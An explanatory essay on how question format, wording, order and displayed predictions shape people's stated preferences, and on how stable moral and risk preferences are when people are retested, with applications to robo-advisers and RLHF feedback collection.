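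These results support the view that people construct their preferences when asked, but they don't rule out a real appetite for risk. Every correlation was positive, which suggests that the tasks measure something in common. The tasks were deliberately varied, so results from more similar ones would probably have correlated more strongly. Questionnaires in which people describe their own attitude to risk also correlate with each other much more strongly than these tasks do. Still, an adviser that replaced its questionnaire with a balloon game couldn't expect to recommend the same portfolios.

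Harder formats can also make confusion look like caution. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, gave 97 economics students two tasks each: a single choice from five or six gambles, and a price list of 10 or 20 rows with a choice between two lotteries in each row. Nine students failed to complete the single choice correctly, and 16 failed to complete the price list correctly. The students practised with real dice for 24 rounds between their first and last answers. Those who made recording errors while practising with the price list tended to choose more cautiously afterwards, but errors had no such effect with the single choice.

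Caferra and colleagues also conclude that price lists produced stronger changes in behaviour. This is less well supported, since they found no systematic shift with either list when they compared each student's first and last answers. The link between errors and caution is more useful for an adviser. If Ruth misreads a 20-row table and her answers come out cautious, the program will put less of her money in shares for a reason unrelated to risk. A couple of comprehension questions would catch some of these errors.

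### Wording

The best-known framing experiment concerns a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Kahneman and Tversky asked 152 people to choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people saw the same options described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. Each person saw only one version, so Kahneman and Tversky didn't observe anyone changing their answer, but the gap implies that at least half of people would answer differently under the two wordings.

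Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra life matters less the further it is from that point. As an illustration, we can use the square root of the number of lives as their value, with a minus sign for losses. Saving 200 people is then worth √200 = 14.1 and the gamble √600 / 3 = 8.2, so people would choose the certain option. When the wording moves the reference point to nobody dying, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −√600 × 2/3 = −16.3, so people would choose the gamble.

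The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people across 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size. If people were otherwise evenly split between the options, an effect of this size would mean that about 63% chose the certain option under one wording and 37% under the other.

Researchers disagree about whether the two versions state the same facts. David Mandel (2014) found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than the gamble. When he specified that the numbers were exact, the framing effect vanished. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity but found the effect remained. Either way, the remedy is to state both the good and bad outcomes. If Ruth reads that a fund "made money in eight of the past ten years and lost money in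 two", she has less to infer from what the company left out. Where a question has no neutral wording, the company can randomly assign people to one of two versions and measure the difference in their answers.

Small changes can matter in feedback for language models too. When Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate the harm of equivalent prompts, two changed their ratings by 15 points or more out of 100.

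Reward models can themselves be sensitive to wording. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten reward models to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative version of the question reversed this. The pattern resembles human framing effects, but the experiment can't show whether the models learned it from the people who supplied the training data.

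### The other options and their order

The laptop example in the first section illustrates the attraction effect. A common explanation is that the inferior laptop gives people an easy reason to choose the one that beats it. Weighing memory against speed is hard, but anybody can see that 2.0 GB is more than 1.7 GB.

This causes problems for models of the Bradley-Terry type. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and a designer adds a poor version of A that 2% of people choose. Extended to three options, the model predicts that A and B will stay level at 49% each. If 59% actually choose A and 39% choose B, a model fitted to those choices scores A above B. It then predicts that 60% of people will choose A when only A and B are on offer, when the true figure is still 50%.

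Researchers disagree about how often the attraction effect occurs outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that it typically appears when numbers describe every attribute, but typically disappears when people experience the product, for example by tasting a drink, or when a photograph conveys even one attribute. Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect with a range of products and displays and got a reliable result in only 11. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who discovered the effect, replied that it occurs only when people notice that one option is worse than another and don't already have a strong preference between the two main options.

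Both sides could be right, and the conditions show a designer roughly when to worry. A film service that shows posters is probably safe. Ruth's adviser is more at risk, because it compares funds in a table of fees, returns and volatility, and a beginner is unlikely to have settled views on how to trade these off. The adviser should avoid including funds that are plainly worse than another in the table, especially if it will learn from her choice.

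The order of questions can have a large effect on answers. In a 1948 American survey, 37% of people said that the United States should admit reporters from communist newspapers when that question came first. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. People who had just demanded access for their own side probably thought of fairness and found it awkward to refuse the other. When researchers repeated the experiment in 1980, the gap was smaller, at 55% against 75%.

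Order doesn't always matter. Caferra and colleagues varied which of the two risk tasks came first and found no detectable effect, although they had only about 20 students for each order. Randomising the order takes almost no effort, so a designer may as well do it everywhere. For a single important comparison, the system can ask again later with the options swapped. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) showed an AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its verdict flipped.

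### Ratings already on the screen

Many recommenders display a predicted rating next to where users enter their own. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues tested the effect of this on a film site. Users shifted their ratings toward the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. Changing the rating scale had much less effect, and users rated fairly consistently across scales.

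People's reliance on predicted ratings does not seem to depend on having forgotten what they watched. In two of the three laboratory experiments described in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and the predictions still influenced their ratings. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that the effect depended on how reliable people believed the system to be, which suggests that they treat a prediction partly as evidence about quality. Displayed recommendations also shift what people are willing to pay, according to ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk on this research.

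A simple model shows the damage. Let t be the rating a person would give without seeing a prediction, p the prediction on the screen, and k the strength of the pull:

rating = t + k(p − t)

If t = 3, p = 4 and k = 0.3, the person gives 3.3 stars. The system was wrong by one star but records an error of only 0.7, so it appears more accurate than it is. It also learns from the 3.3, and its next prediction for a similar film will be too high.

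A designer who knows k and p can recover the original rating as t = (rating − kp) / (1 − k), which gives (3.3 − 1.2) / 0.7 = 3. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explored a similar correction and found it unreliable, probably because the pull varies so much between people and items. Changes to the interface worked better. The simplest is to hide the prediction until the user has rated the item. A service that won't do this should at least store the prediction with the rating.

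### Ratings and rankings of AI answers

Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of collecting feedback on a language model's answers. In one, people rated each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. In the other, people saw two answers together and picked the better one or called them equal. They then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4, and checked whether the two methods agreed on each of 500 pairs.

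The two methods agreed only 40.6% of the time. In most of the mismatches, one method gave a tie and the other a winner; they picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. Ties are common with a 7-point scale, especially since about 80% of the answers scored above 4.

The comparison also doesn't show how format affects one person's answers, because the ratings and rankings may have come from different people. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's rankings matched the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring ratings against rankings by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45/2, or about 63%. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. To learn how format matters for a system built for one user, researchers would need an experiment in which the same people answer in both formats.

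Format also affected which model seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model, then measured how often the chosen answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the answers | Gain from the ratings-trained picker | Gain from the rankings-trained picker |
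|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on rankings looks twice as good as training on ratings when the results are judged by rankings, but slightly worse when they are judged by ratings, although that gap of 0.7 points is too small to mean much. In one example, the people ranking two answers preferred one because it was dense and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the dense answer down. A developer who trains and tests in the same format could easily mistake a better match to the format for a better product.

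### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Most designers respond to these problems by changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people answer to fit the model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of AI systems on people's judgements.)

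Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths, and the researchers used a program to estimate the scoring rules from those preferences alone. Because the researchers had set the rules themselves, they could check the estimate, which is impossible with ordinary preferences.

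The program relies on an assumption about how people compare paths. In the partial return model, people add up the points each path earns. In the regret model, they judge how far each path falls short of the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination and makes three moves. Path A picks up two coins but ends six moves away, while path B goes straight towards the destination and ends two moves away.

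- **Partial return:** A scores −3 + 2 = −1 and B scores −3, so A is better by 2 points.
- **Regret:** A can still finish with −1 + 50 − 6 = 43 points and B with −3 + 50 − 2 = 45, which is the best possible total. A falls short by 2 points and B by none, so B is better.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% preference for either gap, but in opposite directions. A program built on the wrong model will therefore draw the wrong conclusion from an honest answer.

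Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other. They displayed the relevant totals next to each path, with about 40 people per group. They trained people to calculate the totals themselves, with 10 per group. In the third, they changed only the question, with 9 or 10 per group. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

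Displaying the totals made answers fit the intended model much better, and so did training people. Training for the regret model did not carry over to a second game, perhaps because people were tired by then. Changing the question had smaller effects. The wording about immediate outcomes significantly shifted answers, but the wording about decision-making did not. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly moved people towards the regret model instead.

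Whether this improves measurement or only makes answers fit the model depends on the scoring rules the program learns from them. In eight of the ten comparisons with an untrained or uninfluenced group, the program learned rules that led to better play. This is evidence of better measurement, because the program never saw the true rules. One comparison gave a mixed result. In the other, people trained on partial return gave answers that fitted the model much better, but the program learned worse rules from them. The paper concludes that all the training interventions improved the learned rules, but its results contradict this.

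That failure matters more than its one-in-ten frequency suggests. It shows that a better fit between answers and model can accompany a worse estimate of what people value. People also moved towards whichever of two conflicting models the researchers chose, so a good fit after training is no evidence that the model describes how people naturally decide. (Without any training, they were closer to the regret model.)

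A company that trains people to judge chatbot answers has no true scoring rules to check their judgments against. It can still keep an untrained group and compare the two groups' judgments using a measure outside the questionnaire, such as whether users are satisfied with the resulting answers a month later. If training raises agreement but not satisfaction, the company has probably taught people its own assumptions. Clarifying a question is easier to defend than teaching people how to answer it, particularly when the aim is to learn what one user wants. An adviser can ask Ruth "Which portfolio would you rather hold for ten years?" to show her what to think about, but teaching her to compute expected returns replaces the preference the adviser set out to measure.

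### Which format to use

Asking people to choose between options suits a system that will later have to do the same, and things that are hard to score in isolation, such as poems. The main weakness of this method is that a choice between two bad answers looks the same as a choice between two good ones. Offering "about equal" and "neither" fixes some of this. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people used "equal" for 31% of the pairs, and forcing them to pick would have made many of those answers random.

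Ratings are better when the system needs to know whether something is acceptable at all, or when people encounter items one at a time, as they do with films. Ratings also show roughly how much better one item is than another, if the scale is fine enough to avoid frequent ties. The designer has to correct for differences in how people use the scale, as film recommenders already do, and should not show users the system's predictions.

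Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, so it collects a lot of data quickly. But the comparisons are not independent, and a single bad option could affect several of them. For longer lists, it is probably better to ask repeatedly for the best and worst of a few items, which Liang and colleagues found more reliable than ranking.

Free text is most useful before the designer knows what to ask. Ruth might write that she will need £15,000 for a house deposit in two years. No risk scale would have revealed this, and it matters more than whether she scores a 5 or a 7. But people leave out things they care about, so if Ruth doesn't mention fees, the program shouldn't assume she is indifferent to them. The program also has to interpret what she does write, so a sensible approach is to turn her text into a specific choice and ask her to confirm it.

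For a decision as large as £50,000, the adviser should ask about risk in more than one format. It could ask Ruth to rate her willingness to take risks, then to choose between two portfolios with their possible gains and losses shown in pounds. If her answers imply similar portfolios, it can proceed with more confidence. If one answer implies 80% in shares and the other 40%, it should show her both results and ask which portfolio she would be comfortable holding through a bad year.

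## Repeating questions to measure change over time

Asking Ruth about risk in two formats on the same day doesn't show whether she would give the same answers next week. To find out, the adviser has to repeat some of its questions on another day and compare her answers, a procedure called a retest. Companies need to plan retests in advance, because ordinary data rarely include repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used datasets of human feedback on language models seldom contain two ratings of the same answer by the same person. They found some repeats in another dataset, where one participant gave an AI's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another.

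Two studies of kidney allocation show how to run a retest and how easy it is to misread the results. Both asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical patients, like the pair described earlier. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two small experiments with up to ten sessions over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) covers several hundred people over three to five sessions.

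### Choosing the questions and hiding the repeats

Each session in both studies contained 60 comparisons, but the researchers repeated only six cases from one session to the next. Most of the others were random pairs of patients, which hid the repeats and supplied data for fitting a model of each person.

The six cases ranged from easy to hard. Boerstler and colleagues picked three on which they expected nearly everyone to agree and three that they expected to divide people. Keswani and colleagues varied how much the patients' eight features conflicted. In the two easiest cases, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, each patient was ahead on two features and the two were level on the other four. In the hardest two, each patient was ahead on four.

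A retest needs this range because the meaning of a changed answer depends on how close the case is. Someone who changes their answer to an obvious case has probably misread it, but on a close case they may be nearly indifferent between the options. Hand-picked cases can't show how often people change their answers to a typical question, so a company that wants to know this should also repeat a random sample of the questions it normally asks.

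Memory can make people look more consistent than they are. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) cites an early experiment in which about 70% of people correctly repeated their answers after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Some of them would have done so without remembering, by luck or because their opinion hadn't changed. To isolate the effect of memory, Rettig and Struminskaya asked 3,809 members of a German survey panel to recall answers they had given four months earlier on an 11-point scale. People were right 34% of the time when they claimed to remember and 27% of the time when they didn't. They claimed to remember in 31% of cases, so by this estimate memory produced only about 2% of all answers.

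Remembered answers are a bigger problem when the gap between questions is shorter. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, found that 60% of people could reproduce an answer after about 20 minutes, and estimated that 17% did so from memory. A task designed to interfere with their memory didn't reduce the effect. If someone's fresh answers would differ from her earlier ones 32% of the time, but she repeats one in six from memory, the measured disagreement falls to 27%.

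A long gap reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds. The researchers in the kidney studies therefore relied mainly on disguising the repeated questions, by shuffling the order of the features and switching which patient appeared on the left. Switching sides also exposes people who aren't reading. Somebody who always clicks the left-hand patient looks perfectly consistent if the layout never changes, but picks a different patient about half the time if the sides are random. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes the same precaution for judgements of AI answers, with pairs reappearing in reverse order after a substantial delay.

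The order of the surrounding questions seems to matter less, at least for gambles. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed 155 people who made the same 47 choices four times, and 28 people who made 72 choices twelve times on three different days. The two groups agreed with themselves 81% and 76% of the time. Repeating the whole set in the same order made no difference. (It might in an opinion survey, as the 1948 question about communist reporters suggests.)

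People became more consistent as they repeated the choices. *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (Hey, 2001) had investigated this pattern earlier with similar gambles. But their choices didn't move closer to the highest expected value, and in the first experiment they moved further away. People seem to have relied more on simple rules, such as avoiding the gamble with the worst possible outcome. Rising consistency is therefore weak evidence that someone is discovering what she really wants. It also makes change over time harder to measure, which is another reason to discard the first few answers.

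### Counting changes and deciding how often to ask

Both kidney studies use the same basic measure:

response stability = times the person chose her more frequent answer / times she saw the question

Response stability runs from 0.5 to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives the response instability. (Keswani and colleagues describe it the wrong way round in words, but their formula is correct.) Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8 and a response instability of 0.2, or 20%.

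If she picks A with a probability of 0.8 each time, two of her answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, not 20%. The two figures are easy to confuse when comparing studies. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is what we'd expect from people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time (20% instability), although participants could also call a pair equal, which complicates the comparison slightly. They repeated 74% of their initially strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones.

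Calculating 32% disagreement from 20% instability also assumes that everyone is equally unstable. If half the people in a group never change their answers and the rest each give their less common answer 40% of the time, average instability is still 20%, but two answers from the same person disagree only 24% of the time on average.

The number of repeats also affects the result. Response stability counts whichever answer was more common, so it makes people who have answered only a few times look more stable than they are. The table shows the expected response stability of three imaginary people whose preferences never change.

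| Times asked | Average instability of someone who flips a coin | Average instability of someone who picks A 80% of the time | Chance that someone who picks A 90% of the time never switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 82% |
| 6 | 34% | 19% | 53% |
| 10 | 38% | 20% | 35% |
| 20 | 41% | 20% | 12% |

Asking a question twice is enough to estimate how often people in a large group contradict their own answers, provided the researcher reports pairwise disagreement, which doesn't have this bias. But it reveals very little about any one person. If somebody picks A 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate still has a standard error of about 13 percentage points after ten repetitions of one question. Averaging over six such questions reduces this to about 5. For a product, a sensible plan is to repeat a few questions once for everybody and save longer retests for a small, paid group.

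### Attention checks and dropout

An attention check should be a question that any sensible person would answer the same way. For their checks, Boerstler and colleagues used patients who would lose years of life if they received the kidney, and Keswani and colleagues used patients who would gain no years and were certain to reject the organ. Both teams discarded any session in which a participant failed a check. Spicer and colleagues mixed in pairs of gambles in which one was plainly better, and kept only people who chose it at least 83% of the time. When people compare AI answers, a pair of identical answers serves the same purpose. Researchers shouldn't exclude people for answering the ordinary repeated questions inconsistently, since that would remove the inconsistency they want to measure.

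Mistaken clicks can also make preferences look unstable. In their second experiment, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm every choice. People went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so mistakes they noticed can't explain much of the instability.

Removing careless participants probably makes the remaining people's preferences look more stable, and removing unusually slow answers may do the same. Keswani and colleagues dropped answers whose response times were more than two standard deviations from the mean, and Boerstler and colleagues used a cutoff of three. But people tended to take longer over the answers they changed, so dropping slow answers may have removed some real instability. A company whose product will also serve careless customers should report its results with and without the exclusions.

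Researchers now also have to check that a person is answering, because chatbots easily pass ordinary attention checks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in which three chatbots outperformed people on nearly all the survey's quality measures. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, funded the study and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends telling people clearly whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, recording keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. Keystrokes can only be recorded when people type, so a retest should include at least one written answer.

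Dropout is harder to fix. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. Their results cover only the 404 people (29% of those recruited) who completed at least three valid sessions, and 132 of these completed all five. Boerstler and colleagues excluded anyone who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 of 30 people in their first experiment and 52 of 82 in their second. The German panel kept 91% of its members over four months. It pays €4 for each survey and a €10 bonus for completing all six in a year. Its members may be more committed than other participants, but other studies could easily offer a similar bonus.

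People who stay for five sessions about organ transplants are probably more careful than people who leave after one. Keswani and colleagues could partly test this, because everyone saw each repeated case twice in the first session. Comparing those pairs of answers would show whether the people who left were already less consistent, but the paper reports results only for the 404 who stayed for all five sessions. If instability were 15% among those who stayed and 25% among the other 823, it would be 22% across all 1,227.

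### How often people changed their answers

| | Boerstler and colleagues, first experiment | Boerstler and colleagues, second experiment | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Features per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Showings of each repeated case per session | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average instability, from easiest to hardest case | 0.5% to 10% | 0.4% to 14% | 6% to 20% |

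Boerstler and colleagues' abstract gives an average instability of 10–18% for controversial cases, while their discussion gives 10–15%. The results for individual cases fit the discussion's range better. Average instability was 10–14% on the four cases that divided participants, and about 1% or less on the cases where nearly everybody agreed.

Some people were much more consistent than others. In the second experiment, between 15 and 23 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a given controversial case, while three or four chose almost at random. Only five participants were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

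Answers in that experiment were less stable when the choice between the two patients was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and used it to score both patients. The further apart the scores were, the more stable the answers (a rank correlation of 0.54 for the controversial cases). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the instability. One pair differed on all five features and still produced 99% stability, because four of the five favoured the same patient. Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause either. On the controversial cases, people spent an average of 11 to 14 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9 to 10 seconds on the rest.

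Keswani and colleagues found similar links in their larger group. People were less stable on cases that were difficult according to the fitted model, when they took longer to answer, and when they used more features. The researchers measured feature use by the entropy of each person's feature weights, which is 0 for someone who relies on one feature and 2.08 for someone who weighs all eight equally. Stability was about 12 percentage points lower for each extra point of entropy, so going from two equally weighted features to eight would correspond to a fall of about 16 points.

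Two of these links arise partly from how the variables are measured. If someone answers erratically, a Bradley-Terry model gives her small weights, so every case looks like a close call for her. Random answers can also make features look relevant when she is ignoring them, which raises the entropy. Boerstler and colleagues avoided the first problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found that close decisions were less stable. The link with difficulty is therefore probably real, but the one with the number of features is less certain.

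None of the participants had to live with the result. They were laypeople judging imaginary patients, probably for the first time, so many of them may have constructed their preferences as they went. Transplant doctors might have more settled rules, or might waver more because they know what the rules leave out. The time span was also short. Keswani and colleagues' participants took about eight days on average to finish five sessions, so the study can't show how much people's moral views change over years. (Risk preferences have a much longer record of retests.)

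### Comparing models from different sessions

Six repeated cases show only a small part of how somebody decides. Both teams therefore fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, ran the models on the same large set of patient pairs, and counted how often each person's models made the same prediction. If Ruth's models from Monday and Thursday predicted the same choice for nearly every pair, she would seem to be using the same rule on both days.

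Two models can agree by luck, so Keswani and colleagues corrected for chance:

session-model agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 80% of pairs and each picks patient A half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%, so the score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A score of 1 means the predictions are identical, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. The correction is larger when both models favour the same option. If both pick A 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 80% observed agreement scores only 0.38.

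Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which we'd expect if people were gradually changing how they decide. But the rank correlation was only −0.12, so the gap between two sessions barely predicts how well their models agree.

The level of agreement is also hard to interpret, because a model fitted to 60 answers is only a rough estimate of someone's rule. To measure this problem, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser that always applies the same rule. In their second experiment, it favours the patient who has waited longer, then breaks ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. They fitted models to its answers in the same way. The table gives the average agreement for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees.

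| Models compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Perfectly consistent simulated chooser | 88% | 89% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |

In the second experiment, a real person's models disagreed on about 20% of pairs, and the simulated chooser's on about 11%. More than half of the apparent change would therefore have appeared even if nobody's preferences had changed. That share was slightly higher with logistic regression, a simpler method.

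Boerstler and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that people change their decision-making model between sessions. This doesn't follow, because the simulated chooser's answers had no noise. If a real person kept the same weights but sometimes misjudged close cases, the models fitted to their answers would also be less accurate. As a rough example, if each fitted model matches a fixed rule on 94% of pairs and the models' errors are independent, two models agree on 89% of pairs. If noisy answers reduce each model's accuracy to 88.5%, agreement drops to 80%. A modest loss of accuracy could therefore explain the whole gap even if people's weights stayed the same.

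They were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often as models of the same person from different sessions. But they fitted each same-person model to the 60 answers from one session, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, or up to 600 answers. Models fitted to more answers contain less estimation error, so the comparison makes people look less consistent than they are.

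A fairer test would fit every model to the same number of answers. The researchers could split each session into two sets of 30 answers, fit a model to each set, and compare agreement within a session with agreement between sessions. Noise and estimation error would affect both comparisons about equally. If agreement was still lower between sessions on different days, that would be evidence of change over time.

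### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each measure to form four groups. They then looked at how each group's fitted models changed between sessions and proposed an explanation.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Begin with few features and rely more and more on the most important one |
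| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplify in the same way, but begin with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Keep weighing many features, with little change over time |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Shift weight between many features, or answer more randomly |

Simplifying could be a good or bad sign. A participant who starts with eight features and ends with two may have worked out what she cares about, or she may be tired. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the choices alone can't distinguish these. They also asked people who finished all five sessions to rate each feature's importance. The two groups with stable answers tended to claim that they used more features than their choices suggested, so being consistent didn't mean that people could describe their own rule accurately. (The difference between groups was borderline, and it didn't appear when people ranked the features or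 described their strategy in words.)

The evidence for the last mechanism is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift" in the least stable group. But they define model shift as a running total of squared changes in feature importance, which can never fall. The total would rise even for someone with a fixed rule, because estimation error changes the fitted importances every time. It would be more informative to compare the rise with that of a simulated person whose answers are equally noisy but whose rule never changes.

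The method for sorting people into groups has a similar problem. As printed, the formula adds up the agreement scores between consecutive sessions without dividing by the number of scores. Someone who attended three sessions and scored 0.9 on both comparisons gets 1.8, while someone who attended five and scored only 0.5 on all four gets 2.0. If the researchers applied the formula as written, it classed some people as unstable only because they missed sessions. Among the 404 participants, 86 attended three sessions, 186 attended four and 132 attended five, so this could have changed which group many of them were in. Averaging the scores instead of adding them would fix the problem.

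The two measures also have a rank correlation of 0.65. Noisy answers lower both, which is probably why three quarters of participants fell into the two groups where the measures match. The groups help describe who is hard to model, but they don't yet show that there are four kinds of people.

### What instability does to prediction

Keswani and colleagues next tested how well AI models could predict each group's choices. For each person, they trained two types of neural network on 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the rest. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's pooled answers.

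The error rate of the network built on the Bradley-Terry formula was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. For GPT-2 the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal models in every group.

A model will almost inevitably predict some people's choices less accurately than others', because some people answer less consistently. Even a model that has learned exactly which patient each person usually picks will be wrong 5% of the time for someone who makes her usual choice 95% of the time, and 20% of the time for someone who makes it 80% of the time. That gap of 15 percentage points comes entirely from how consistently each person answers. A company can use it to identify the customers its system will serve worst, but it doesn't show that the model has learned their preferences incorrectly or that their preferences have changed.

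Error that grows over time is better evidence of change, because a constant level of noise would not produce it. Keswani and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry network on a single session and tested it on all later comparisons. In the least stable group, error rose with the number of comparisons since training. The increase was significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other.

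The rise was small, however. For models trained on the first session, the paper's regression implies that error in this group rose from about 27% at the tenth later comparison to about 31% at the 240th. In the most stable group, it rose by about 2 points over the same range. The initial difference between the groups was therefore much larger than any change over the following week.

Even this rise in error might not reflect changing preferences. If people got bored and answered later sessions more randomly, a model trained on the first session would also predict those sessions less accurately. Researchers could check by training a model on the last session and predicting the earlier ones. Error should be higher for earlier sessions if preferences had drifted, but lower if answers had only become noisier.

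## How stable preferences about risk and medical treatment are

A company that retests its customers' preferences needs a benchmark. Studies of attitudes to risk and of the treatment patients want near the end of life can provide one, because researchers in both fields have long asked people the same questions more than once. Financial advisers choose portfolios, and doctors withhold resuscitation, partly on the basis of such answers.

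### How consistently people answer questions about risk

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running survey panels, with 579,114 respondents and gaps of up to 20 years between answers. They sorted the measures into three types. Propensity measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, as Ruth's 10-point question does. Frequency measures ask how often people do risky things, such as drinking. Behavioural measures are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping a virtual balloon.

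| Type of measure | Average reliability | Most reliable domain | Least reliable domain | Average correlation with others of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | Recreation, 0.66 | Work, 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | Smoking, 0.91 | Ethics, 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | Investment, 0.33 | Insurance, 0.21 | 0.20 |

Reliability here is the correlation we'd expect between people's first and second sets of answers if they answered again immediately, with no memory of their first answers. By the same calculation as for the six risk tasks, whichever of two people scores higher the first time will score higher again about 71% of the time if reliability is 0.61, but only about 58% if it is 0.25.

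Ruth's drop from 7 on Monday to 5 on Thursday halved her allocation to shares, but it is weak evidence that her attitude to risk changed. If customers' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a reliability of 0.61 means that the random error in one rating has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.39, or about 1.2 points. For customers whose attitudes haven't changed, the difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and roughly a quarter of these customers would change their rating by 2 points or more.

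### Reliability, change and the speed of change

Retest correlations usually fall as the gap between answers grows. Bagaïni and colleagues describe the fall with three numbers:

retest correlation after t years = R × (1 − C × (1 − Sᵗ))

R is the reliability. C is the share of reliable differences between people that comes from things that can change, such as their circumstances. S is the fraction of that changeable part that carries over from one year to the next. When t is 0, the correlation is R. As t grows, it approaches R × (1 − C), the part due to lasting differences between people.

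The table shows what the formula predicts if C is 0.4 and S is 0.7. These values are only illustrative. Using them in both rows is reasonable because the researchers found broadly similar patterns of change for all three types of measure.

| Measure | Immediately | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (R = 0.61) | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Behavioural task (R = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

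An adviser that retested its customers after a year and got a correlation of 0.5 would have an ordinary result for a self-rating and a remarkably good one for a task. (The companion site, *Meta-Analyses of the Temporal Stability and Convergent Validity of Risk Preference Measures*, links to the individual correlations, so a company can look up measures closer to its own.)

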